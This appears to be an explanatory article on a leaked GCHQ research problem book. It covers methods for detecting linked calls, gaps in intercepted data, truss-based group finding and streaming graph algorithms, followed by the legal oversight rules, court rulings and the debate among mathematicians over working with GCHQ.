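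PCG still depends on B's calls being evenly spread, so the NSA was working on a better way to measure time. The method grouped phones with similar habits and measured time in calls made by the group instead of in seconds. GCHQ illustrated this with its own staff, who couldn't bring phones into the building. When an employee answers a morning voicemail at five o'clock, many hours have passed but GCHQ phones have made only a few calls, so the link between the two events becomes visible.

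Another NSA approach modelled the cause directly, by testing whether B's calls were better explained as random background calls or as responses to A. When the model was right, this test could be tens of times as powerful as the best general methods at low false positive rates.

### How far to trust a coincidence

Testing these methods was difficult because GCHQ rarely knew which people had triggered each other's calls, so for telephony it created test data with known answers. Researchers took 18 weeks of call times, chose pairs of phones, A and B, and shifted one phone's history by a whole number of weeks. This broke any real link but kept the daily and weekly rhythms. To make a "causal" pair, they added artificial calls to B's history, each following the end of one of A's calls after a random delay drawn from an exponential distribution. A test that does well on this data can detect these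 artificial responses, but real people may behave differently.

The internet dataset used only real times. It had 431,689 random pairs and 45,932 pairs that experts expected to include a relatively high share of true links, although they didn't know which pairs those were. As with quasi-power, such data can be used to rank tests but not to measure their detection rates.

In a whole country, many phones will be active at the same times by chance. So when GCHQ looked for phones bought in the same batch, it started with nearly consecutive numbers and counted how often two of them contacted the same third party within a few minutes of each other. It scored 20 million random pairs and set the threshold so that only about 20 of them, or one in a million, would pass. Many of the candidate pairs passed. GCHQ rejected its general timing software for this task because the software had too little statistical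 power without the requirement of a shared contact.

Even a real correlation doesn't prove that a message passed, because two strangers may each phone a friend after the same goal in a football match.

HIDDEN OTTER, a 2010 prototype, followed time-ordered chains of internet connections to look for botnets and for routes through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. GCHQ described it as essentially a reinvention of Chains. The order of internet connections could be hard to establish. GCHQ's stored copy of FIVE ALIVE gave times only to the second, so about a million records could share a timestamp. The live stream was accurate to the microsecond, but the clocks on different probes were not synchronised, so a reply on one link could appear to precede the request on another. GCHQ suggested measuring the clock difference by finding the same connection on both links.

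Later published research addresses the case where only a few events are related. *Detecting weak dependence in computer network traffic patterns by using higher criticism* (2019), a journal paper that GCHQ sponsored, studies tests that still work as the number of events grows and the share that depends on another stream shrinks towards zero. Higher criticism tests for an excess of small p-values, whereas Fisher's method combines all the p-values. Among 1,000 unrelated events, for example, about ten should have p below 0.01. If 25 do, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, even if the other 975 events look ordinary. The paper applies the method to traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory's network and finds causal links. An office network suits this kind of analysis because its owner can record nearly everything.

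### The missing calls

Two datasets show how much of one country's phone activity GCHQ missed. SOLID INK, taken from billing records, covers three weeks in 2007 and contains 2.7 billion events among 74 million numbers. FLUID INK contains what GCHQ intercepted of roughly the same activity, which was 136 million events among 15 million numbers. The agency had seen about one event in 20 and one number in five. GCHQ's main explanation was that it mostly intercepted international calls. Some of the difference may also be text messages, which the billing records include and the intercepted data may not.

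Researchers at the institute's 2008 graph mining workshop compared intercepted calls with billing records. They had to follow chains of contacts "much, much further" through the intercepted calls to reach everyone who was within two hops in the billing records. Canada's signals agency later largely confirmed the result.

An analyst who stops at two hops may therefore miss a target's closest associates. If two brothers in the same city call each other daily and both occasionally call a cousin abroad, the intercepted data would link them only through the cousin, two hops apart. Without the cousin, it would not link them at all. The gaps can also create closed loops. If a student abroad and her mother at home both make plenty of local calls, but GCHQ collects only their calls to each other, they look like two people with secret phones.

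Longer chains would not easily solve the problem, because each extra hop brings in many more strangers. GCHQ hoped that the two datasets would help the mathematicians decide what to measure instead. It also suggested deleting some emails from the public dataset of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which it regarded as complete, to test how well a method works with missing data. Deleting emails at random would be too easy a test, though, because interception misses whole categories of calls.

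### Groups that grew too large

Besides finding individual links, analysts wanted to start from a few known targets and find the rest of their cell. The strictest definition of a close group is a clique, in which everyone contacts everyone else, so one missing link between two people disqualifies a group. The NSA had proposed a looser structure called a truss. For any k of 3 or more, a k-truss is a connected graph with at least two points in which every edge belongs to at least k − 2 triangles. This means any two people who are in contact share at least k − 2 other contacts within the group.

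Five people who all call each other form a 5-truss, because each pair shares the other three as contacts. If two of them stop calling each other, the five are no longer a clique, but they all still belong to a 4-truss. Trusses are much easier to find than large cliques. A program deletes every edge that belongs to too few triangles and repeats this until no such edges remain.

An institute report of October 2008 describes an experiment that found huge trusses in communications graphs, even at k = 17, where every pair in contact must share at least 15 other contacts. The results surprised GCHQ, since one would expect such a strict condition to leave small, close-knit groups.

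Huge trusses may form partly because the definition requires neighbours to be closely linked but doesn't limit how far the group extends. Two cliques of 17 people with one member in common make a single 17-truss, and a third clique can attach to the second, and so on. But the researchers had also split the trusses at such shared members, and huge ones remained. A group of many thousands would be no use for finding a cell. GCHQ asked why the huge trusses form, and whether a better definition could capture something like a closed loop without producing them.

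### Graphs that arrive as a stream

All of this is harder on a stream, where the program sees each call only once. Random sampling, the usual shortcut with big data, destroys the small structures that interested GCHQ. If a program keeps a random 1% of the edges in a graph, a given triangle has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

GCHQ assumed that an algorithm could store a little information about each phone but could not store every edge, and that it could do only a small, fixed amount of work per call. Comparing all pairs was infeasible because the 15 million phone numbers in FLUID INK make over 100 trillion pairs.

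Some quantities are easy to estimate within these limits. A method called HyperLogLog, for example, estimates how many different numbers contact a phone. It converts each number into a fixed string of random-looking bits and records the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. About one string in 1,000 begins with ten zeros, so a longest run of ten suggests roughly 1,000 different callers. Repeated calls from the same number produce the same string, so they don't change the estimate. A single estimate of this kind is crude, so the method combines many. This would be enough to spot a pizza node. GCHQ wanted to know if a similar method could count cliques and other small patterns, with limits on the error.

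The whole area is called exploratory data analysis, which means looking for interesting features without a hypothesis to test. GCHQ asked for plots that update as data arrives, and admitted that the displays it was preparing for the 2012 Olympics were not mathematically sophisticated. It also wanted to detect abnormal behaviour without labelled examples. One simple idea was to assume the first items in a stream were normal and use them as the known positives for a positive-only learning method, though any attack already under way at the start would then count as normal.

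### Graphs whose old edges expire

GCHQ already had a tool, DynamicGraph, that dropped old contacts from the network around chosen targets. GCHQ developed it to follow the communications of foreign officials visiting London for a G20 summit in 2009, and later used it mainly for counter-terrorism. The new problem was to remove old edges across the entire graph, either by keeping only the latest events or by letting the weight of each edge decay.

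One of GCHQ's questions is whether there is a path between A and B that uses only edges seen since time t. A program can answer this exactly by keeping a spanning forest, a set of edges that connects every pair of nodes that can be connected but contains no cycles. When a new edge would close a cycle, the program adds it and deletes the oldest edge on the cycle. To answer a query, it finds the only path between A and B in the forest. The answer is yes if the oldest edge on that path dates from t or later.

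Suppose A and B are in contact at time 1, A and C at time 3, and B and C at time 5. The last contact closes a cycle, so the program deletes the oldest edge, from time 1. The remaining path from A through C to B has its oldest edge at time 3. Contacts from time 2 onward therefore connect A and B, but contacts from time 4 onward do not. The deletion can't cause a wrong answer, because any route that used the old edge can follow the newer edges around the cycle instead.

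Crouch, McGregor and Stubbs published this method in 2013, in *Dynamic Graphs in the Sliding-Window Model*, two years after GCHQ asked the question. The forest never has more edges than points, so a network the size of SOLID INK would need at most 74 million edges in place of 2.7 billion events. With a suitable data structure, an update takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of phones, slightly more than the fixed amount of work that GCHQ had in mind. If an agency has several collection sites, each can keep its own forest and send only that, because the oldest edge on a cycle at one site is still the oldest on that cycle when the data is combined.

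The forest works less well for GCHQ's other problems. It gives the wrong distance in the example, where A and B were in direct contact at time 1 but are now two steps apart in the forest. GCHQ also wanted to measure distances and receive alerts when two groups of targets came close to each other. A path in the forest also doesn't mean that information could have flowed along it. A could have sent B a message through C, but B could not have replied by the same route, because C's contact with A came first.

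In a graph with a giant component, two ordinary phones will usually be connected, so finding a connection tells an analyst very little. The forest is more useful for finding closed loops. If the program removes all edges older than t, the remaining trees are exactly the components of the recent graph, including the small ones. The choice of t matters a great deal. With a window of one week, a couple who phone each other every day and everyone else once a month would often look like a closed loop.

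## Technical, legal and ethical reactions

The problem book was more than four years old when it became public. The Benton Institute's digest valued it for details of GCHQ's data mining, "at least as it was in September 2011". Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who covers American surveillance, was more interested in what it implied for current policy, and within days posted page-by-page notes on her blog, emptywheel.

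Wheeler was troubled that GCHQ removed pizza nodes without considering that one of them might matter. Her example was the Tsarnaev brothers, who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 and, she wrote, had worked in that kind of business. GCHQ had a good reason to remove these numbers, since a single one could swamp a search. But it could have separately checked the removed numbers against its list of targets' phone numbers and email addresses.

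She also pointed out that when President Obama limited searches of American phone records to two hops in 2014, analysts were already stopping there. The institute's own research suggests that such a limit also protects people much less when the data is good. Two hops through nearly complete billing records, like those in the American programme, reach far more of a person's real contacts than two hops through GCHQ's patchy intercepts.

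A commenter who claimed experience of similar work disputed many of Wheeler's notes, and was right on at least two points. GCHQ sampled each link for 15 minutes to decide which links to collect from, whereas Wheeler had connected the sampling with hacking. GCHQ also complained of the "surprisingly little impact" of supervised learning, not of machine learning in general.

### Open research on the same questions

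The Bristol Cable wrote in 2017 that it wasn't clear whether the institute had done the research GCHQ proposed. By then at least one of the institute's members, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy, had published on a central question in the book. His 2014 paper with Nicholas Heard of Imperial College London, *A test for dependence between two point processes on the real line*, gave a new way to test whether one series of events triggers another.

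Suppose someone sends ten emails, and six of them come within ten minutes of an email from A. This is only surprising if those ten-minute periods make up a small part of the sender's usual activity. The test therefore compares the share of emails in the periods, k/n, with the share of activity they cover, u:

ℓ = ((k/n)/u)^(k/n) × ((1 − k/n)/(1 − u))^(1 − k/n)

If the periods cover 60% of the activity, ℓ is 1 and there is no sign of a link. If they cover 20%, ℓ is about 1.47. Raising this to the tenth power, for the ten emails, gives about 46, so the timings are about 46 times more likely if A triggers some of the emails than if A has no effect.

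Nobody knows in advance how quickly people respond, so the program tries every response time in the data and keeps the one with the highest ℓ. Trying many response times makes a high ℓ more likely by chance, so the paper derives an exact p-value that accounts for this.

The test measures time by the sender's estimated activity, so an hour in a busy period counts for more than an hour at night. This deals with the main weakness of PRIME TIME, which assumed a constant rate, and resembles the NSA's idea of measuring time in calls. Rubin-Delanchy and Heard also mention Fisher's method, which GCHQ's PCG test used, as another way to analyse the same measurements.

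They tried the test on the Enron emails, which the problem book had also offered to researchers. For one employee who had exchanged emails with 12 colleagues in 2001, they tested whether emails from each colleague triggered emails from the employee to each of the 12. Of the 144 combinations, 18 passed a threshold designed to keep false discoveries to about 10%. In ten of these, the employee was replying to the sender.

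The other eight suggested that information had passed to a third person, but only one is convincing. A colleague sent an update on legislation in California, and 51 minutes later the employee began writing to someone else under the same subject line. At least two of those emails went to that person alone, so they weren't copies of a reply. In another case the subject lines clearly match, but the employee's emails to the two colleagues have the same time lag, so they may be a single email sent to both. Rubin-Delanchy and Heard accept that some of the 18 are false positives, partly because people send emails in bursts and the model didn't allow for this.

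Timing alone worked well for finding replies but was much less reliable for finding messages passed on, even in data with far fewer gaps than GCHQ's. The researchers also had to read subject lines to tell which results were real. GCHQ classed subject lines as content, so its own researchers could rarely have made this check on people who weren't targets.

The paper fits GCHQ's plan to publish general methods after testing them on public data, but it is weak evidence of secret work because Rubin-Delanchy could have written it without seeing the problem book. Neuroscientists have spent decades testing whether one neuron's activity triggers another's, and the Enron emails are an obvious choice for anyone who needs public data.

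He stayed in the field. The University of Bristol (2023) announced a grant for his part in a six-university programme on networks, whose aims include tackling cybercrime and cutting carbon emissions from electricity. The programme and the GCHQ-sponsored 2019 paper on computer traffic are both open research on one of GCHQ's four problem areas.

### The rules for researchers

Wheeler suspected that researchers had riskier access to raw data than ordinary analysts did. The problem book's legal appendix describes the limits researchers worked under. It first states that GCHQ "always complies with UK law", and a footnote adds that most of its work also complies with the laws and policies of its Five Eyes partners.

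The main law was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. It required GCHQ to limit how much intercepted material it kept and passed on, and gave extra protection to people in the United Kingdom. GCHQ also had to be able to show that its actions were necessary and proportionate, for the sake of national security, the country's economic well-being, or preventing and detecting serious crime. Staff usually did this by logging a justification under the Human Rights Act. For work on bulk metadata, GCHQ gave the institute's researchers these rules:

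- If they didn't expect an analysis to target an individual, they did not have to record anything.
- If they searched for named individuals, or for behaviour so specific that only a few people would fit, they had to log a justification.
- If they searched for people or organisations from the Five Eyes countries, or used content, they also needed "Sensitive Targeting Approval".

A researcher could therefore compute the components of a whole country's call graph without leaving a record. Researchers had to keep a log only when their criteria were narrow enough to pick out a few people. GCHQ wanted methods that gave analysts very short lists of leads, so a successful project would probably require a log eventually, but all the earlier processing of everyone else's calls would go unlogged.

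The log was mostly a formality. GCHQ told researchers to give national security as the reason, with a priority of "1" and a standard code for research into "general purpose capabilities" that might meet present or future needs. They didn't need a new log for similar later work if they had worded the first one "just general enough" to cover it. They had to log searches of live streams after running them, because the form required the number of results.

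Christopher Parsons describes similar guidance for GCHQ's cyber defence staff in *GCHQ Summaries*, a catalogue of leaked documents. Those staff needed to give only short, clear reasons. Such a log could help an auditor see who had run a search and when, but it would be much less useful for judging whether the search was proportionate, since every researcher gave the same reason.

In 2011, GCHQ could offer the institute only anonymised versions of SOLID INK and FLUID INK, the billing records and matching intercepts from 2007, because it could not legally keep the originals for four years. It still had the calling patterns of 74 million numbers.

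### Whether mass analysis is intrusive in itself

GCHQ's rules treated privacy as at stake mainly when someone singled out a person or read the content of communications. Critics think the intrusion starts earlier, when the agency collects everyone's data and runs programs on it. Leinster (2014), in *Should mathematicians cooperate with GCHQ?*, called "it's only metadata" a misconception and quoted the NSA's former legal counsel as saying that "metadata absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life".

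The Intercept reported that one of GCHQ's main stores of records included details of people's search engine queries, social media activity and use of tools for browsing anonymously. GCHQ described some of its techniques as "population-scale" data mining. Someone with access to a person's searches and contacts might well discover an illness or an affair without reading any messages.

Many people don't mind this because they expect nobody will ever look at their records, and Leinster accepted that they may be right. According to Parsons, GCHQ checked six months of data from British phone and internet lines it had intercepted under individual warrants, and found that staff had viewed only 3% of it. If staff viewed so little of the data on people they had deliberately chosen, they probably viewed a much smaller share of everyone else's.

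The methods in the problem book, however, can work without a person looking at the data. A program that searches for closed loops has to process everyone's calls, and it may then show an analyst a student and her mother because GCHQ missed their other calls. More broadly, Leinster also worried that a secretive agency with this much data could discourage dissent and journalism even if it rarely used the data.

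Richard Pinch, GCHQ's strategic adviser for mathematics research, replied in the London Mathematical Society's newsletter that a strict legal and policy framework ensured that the agencies' activities were "at all times legal, authorised, necessary and proportionate". He added that their oversight was among the most rigorous in the world. On 30 April 2014 Leinster answered that Pinch had disputed none of his specific facts, and quoted a GCHQ lawyer as saying that Britain had "a light oversight regime compared with the US". The next day he wrote that almost the same statement from GCHQ appeared in dozens of news stories. In May a committee of MPs called the oversight "not fit for purpose".

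Whether bulk surveillance is proportionate depends partly on how well it works. In a further reply in June, Leinster pointed out that the NSA had repeatedly credited its bulk surveillance with stopping 54 terrorist plots, until its director conceded to a Senate committee that the true number was at most one or two. In the problem book, which was still secret at the time, GCHQ gave some evidence that bulk surveillance does work. It wrote that examining small components of the call graph could "yield valuable intelligence", and cited an internal report, but described no cases. An outsider therefore can't tell how much intelligence this produced or whether targeted surveillance could have found it.

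### The courts and the current law

The campaign group Privacy International challenged the intelligence agencies' collection and use of bulk data before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against them. In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the agencies had breached the right to privacy by collecting communications records in bulk from phone and internet companies and by holding large datasets of personal information. It found that each breach ended when the government publicly admitted to the practice in 2015. In 2018 the tribunal also ruled that foreign secretaries had given GCHQ too much freedom to decide what the companies had to hand over.

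Most of the data in the problem book came from GCHQ's own probes. In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on that kind of interception in *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom*. It accepted bulk interception in principle, but found that Britain's rules under the 2000 Act had violated the right to privacy. No independent body had approved the warrants, and staff could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation. The problem book's rules had a similar weakness, because a researcher who singled someone out usually only had to log it.

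The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced those rules. A minister who issues a bulk interception warrant now needs a judicial commissioner's approval, and national security must be one of the grounds. Economic well-being can be another ground only where it is relevant to national security. The Act still protects metadata less than content. GCHQ needs a separate warrant to select a person's content from bulk data if that person is known to be in the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), but it doesn't need one to select the person's metadata. In 2024 Parliament loosened the Act's rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

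### The dispute among mathematicians

Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, wrote his article in response to the first Snowden leaks, two years before the problem book became public. He mainly argued that mathematicians could choose whether to help GCHQ. Individuals could refuse to work for it, heads of department could refuse staff leave to do so, and the London Mathematical Society could turn down its money. In a later version for New Scientist, which Boing Boing (2014) quoted, he added that mathematical societies could stop printing the agencies' job adverts or even expel members who worked for them.

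Leinster also argued that mathematicians at GCHQ "may have little idea how their work will be used", unlike the physicists of the 1940s, who knew they were building a bomb. Malcolm MacCallum, who had succeeded Rees as director of the Heilbronn Institute, replied that GCHQ's mathematicians would be amused by this, though he conceded that the agency shared information internally on a "need to know" basis. Leinster answered that he had spoken to mathematicians who had worked there over a summer or a sabbatical and now regretted it, because they hadn't known about the mass surveillance.

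The problem book supports MacCallum to some extent. In it, GCHQ told the institute's researchers plainly that it collected metadata in bulk to find terrorists, spies and botnets, so anyone who read the book must have known about the mass surveillance. But a researcher who gave GCHQ a working method had no say over whom the agency would later use it on, and the standard justification for the research covered needs that GCHQ had not yet specified.

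Ciaran McCreesh, who worked on finding similarities between graphs, commented on Leinster's blog that his research could help design drugs or biological weapons, and could help catch tax evaders or identify donors to a political group a government disliked. He would rather the NSA spent its money on research that benefits everyone than on more people to listen to phone calls. Leinster agreed that it was absurd to give a piece of basic research a moral value, but thought whether to accept the agency's money was a separate question.

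This answer works better for open research than for the secret half of the institute's work. Anyone can use a published theorem, including people who want to protect themselves from surveillance, but a secret method for finding closed loops in intercepted calls benefits GCHQ and its allies, and the agency may keep it secret to stay ahead. A mathematician could therefore accept GCHQ's money for open work and refuse classified work without contradiction, but a Heilbronn fellowship doesn't offer that choice.

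Funding may also affect what people are willing to say. One commenter with an NSA grant for open research in combinatorics said the grant made him more eager to see the agency reformed, because he wanted to feel better about taking its money. He could say this publicly, but the institute's members can't discuss their classified work.

Leinster also objected to how universities had decided to work with the institute. Imperial College London, King's College London and University College London had set up joint research posts with it, and in at least one case, he wrote, nobody had consulted the department about the ethics, which later caused resentment. He argued that agreeing to work with GCHQ was as political as refusing, even if heads of department might prefer to stay out of politics. He suggested that mathematics departments adopt ethics policies, as medicine and psychology already had.

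After the leak, The Bristol Cable asked the institute how it made sure nobody used its research to undermine human rights. The institute declined to comment and referred the newspaper to the university's press office, which referred it to GCHQ. The Cable didn't contact GCHQ. The newspaper was also concerned that "economic well-being" could justify spying on trade unionists or environmental activists. The book lists economic well-being as a legal ground for GCHQ's work, but instructs the institute's researchers to give national security as their reason.

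Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, criticised a separate scheme in which GCHQ recognises universities as centres of excellence in cyber security. He told the Cable that he "wouldn't touch this sort of deal with the proverbial barge-pole". According to Anderson, GCHQ's selection committee at first rejected Cambridge because he refused to take part, but the university gained the status in 2013 anyway. He considered GCHQ's attempts to control university security research annoying but mostly ineffective.

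In July 2021, the Heilbronn Institute made a public case for its work in its *Statement on the Value of Pure Mathematics in Security*. The statement says that more than 200 mathematicians had been members since 2005, and that they help with both of GCHQ's missions, intelligence and cybersecurity. Its examples are all about protecting information. It explains, for instance, that the RSA encryption system is secure because large numbers are hard to factorise. It mentions data science briefly, in a list of other useful subjects, and doesn't discuss bulk data or the objections to analysing it.
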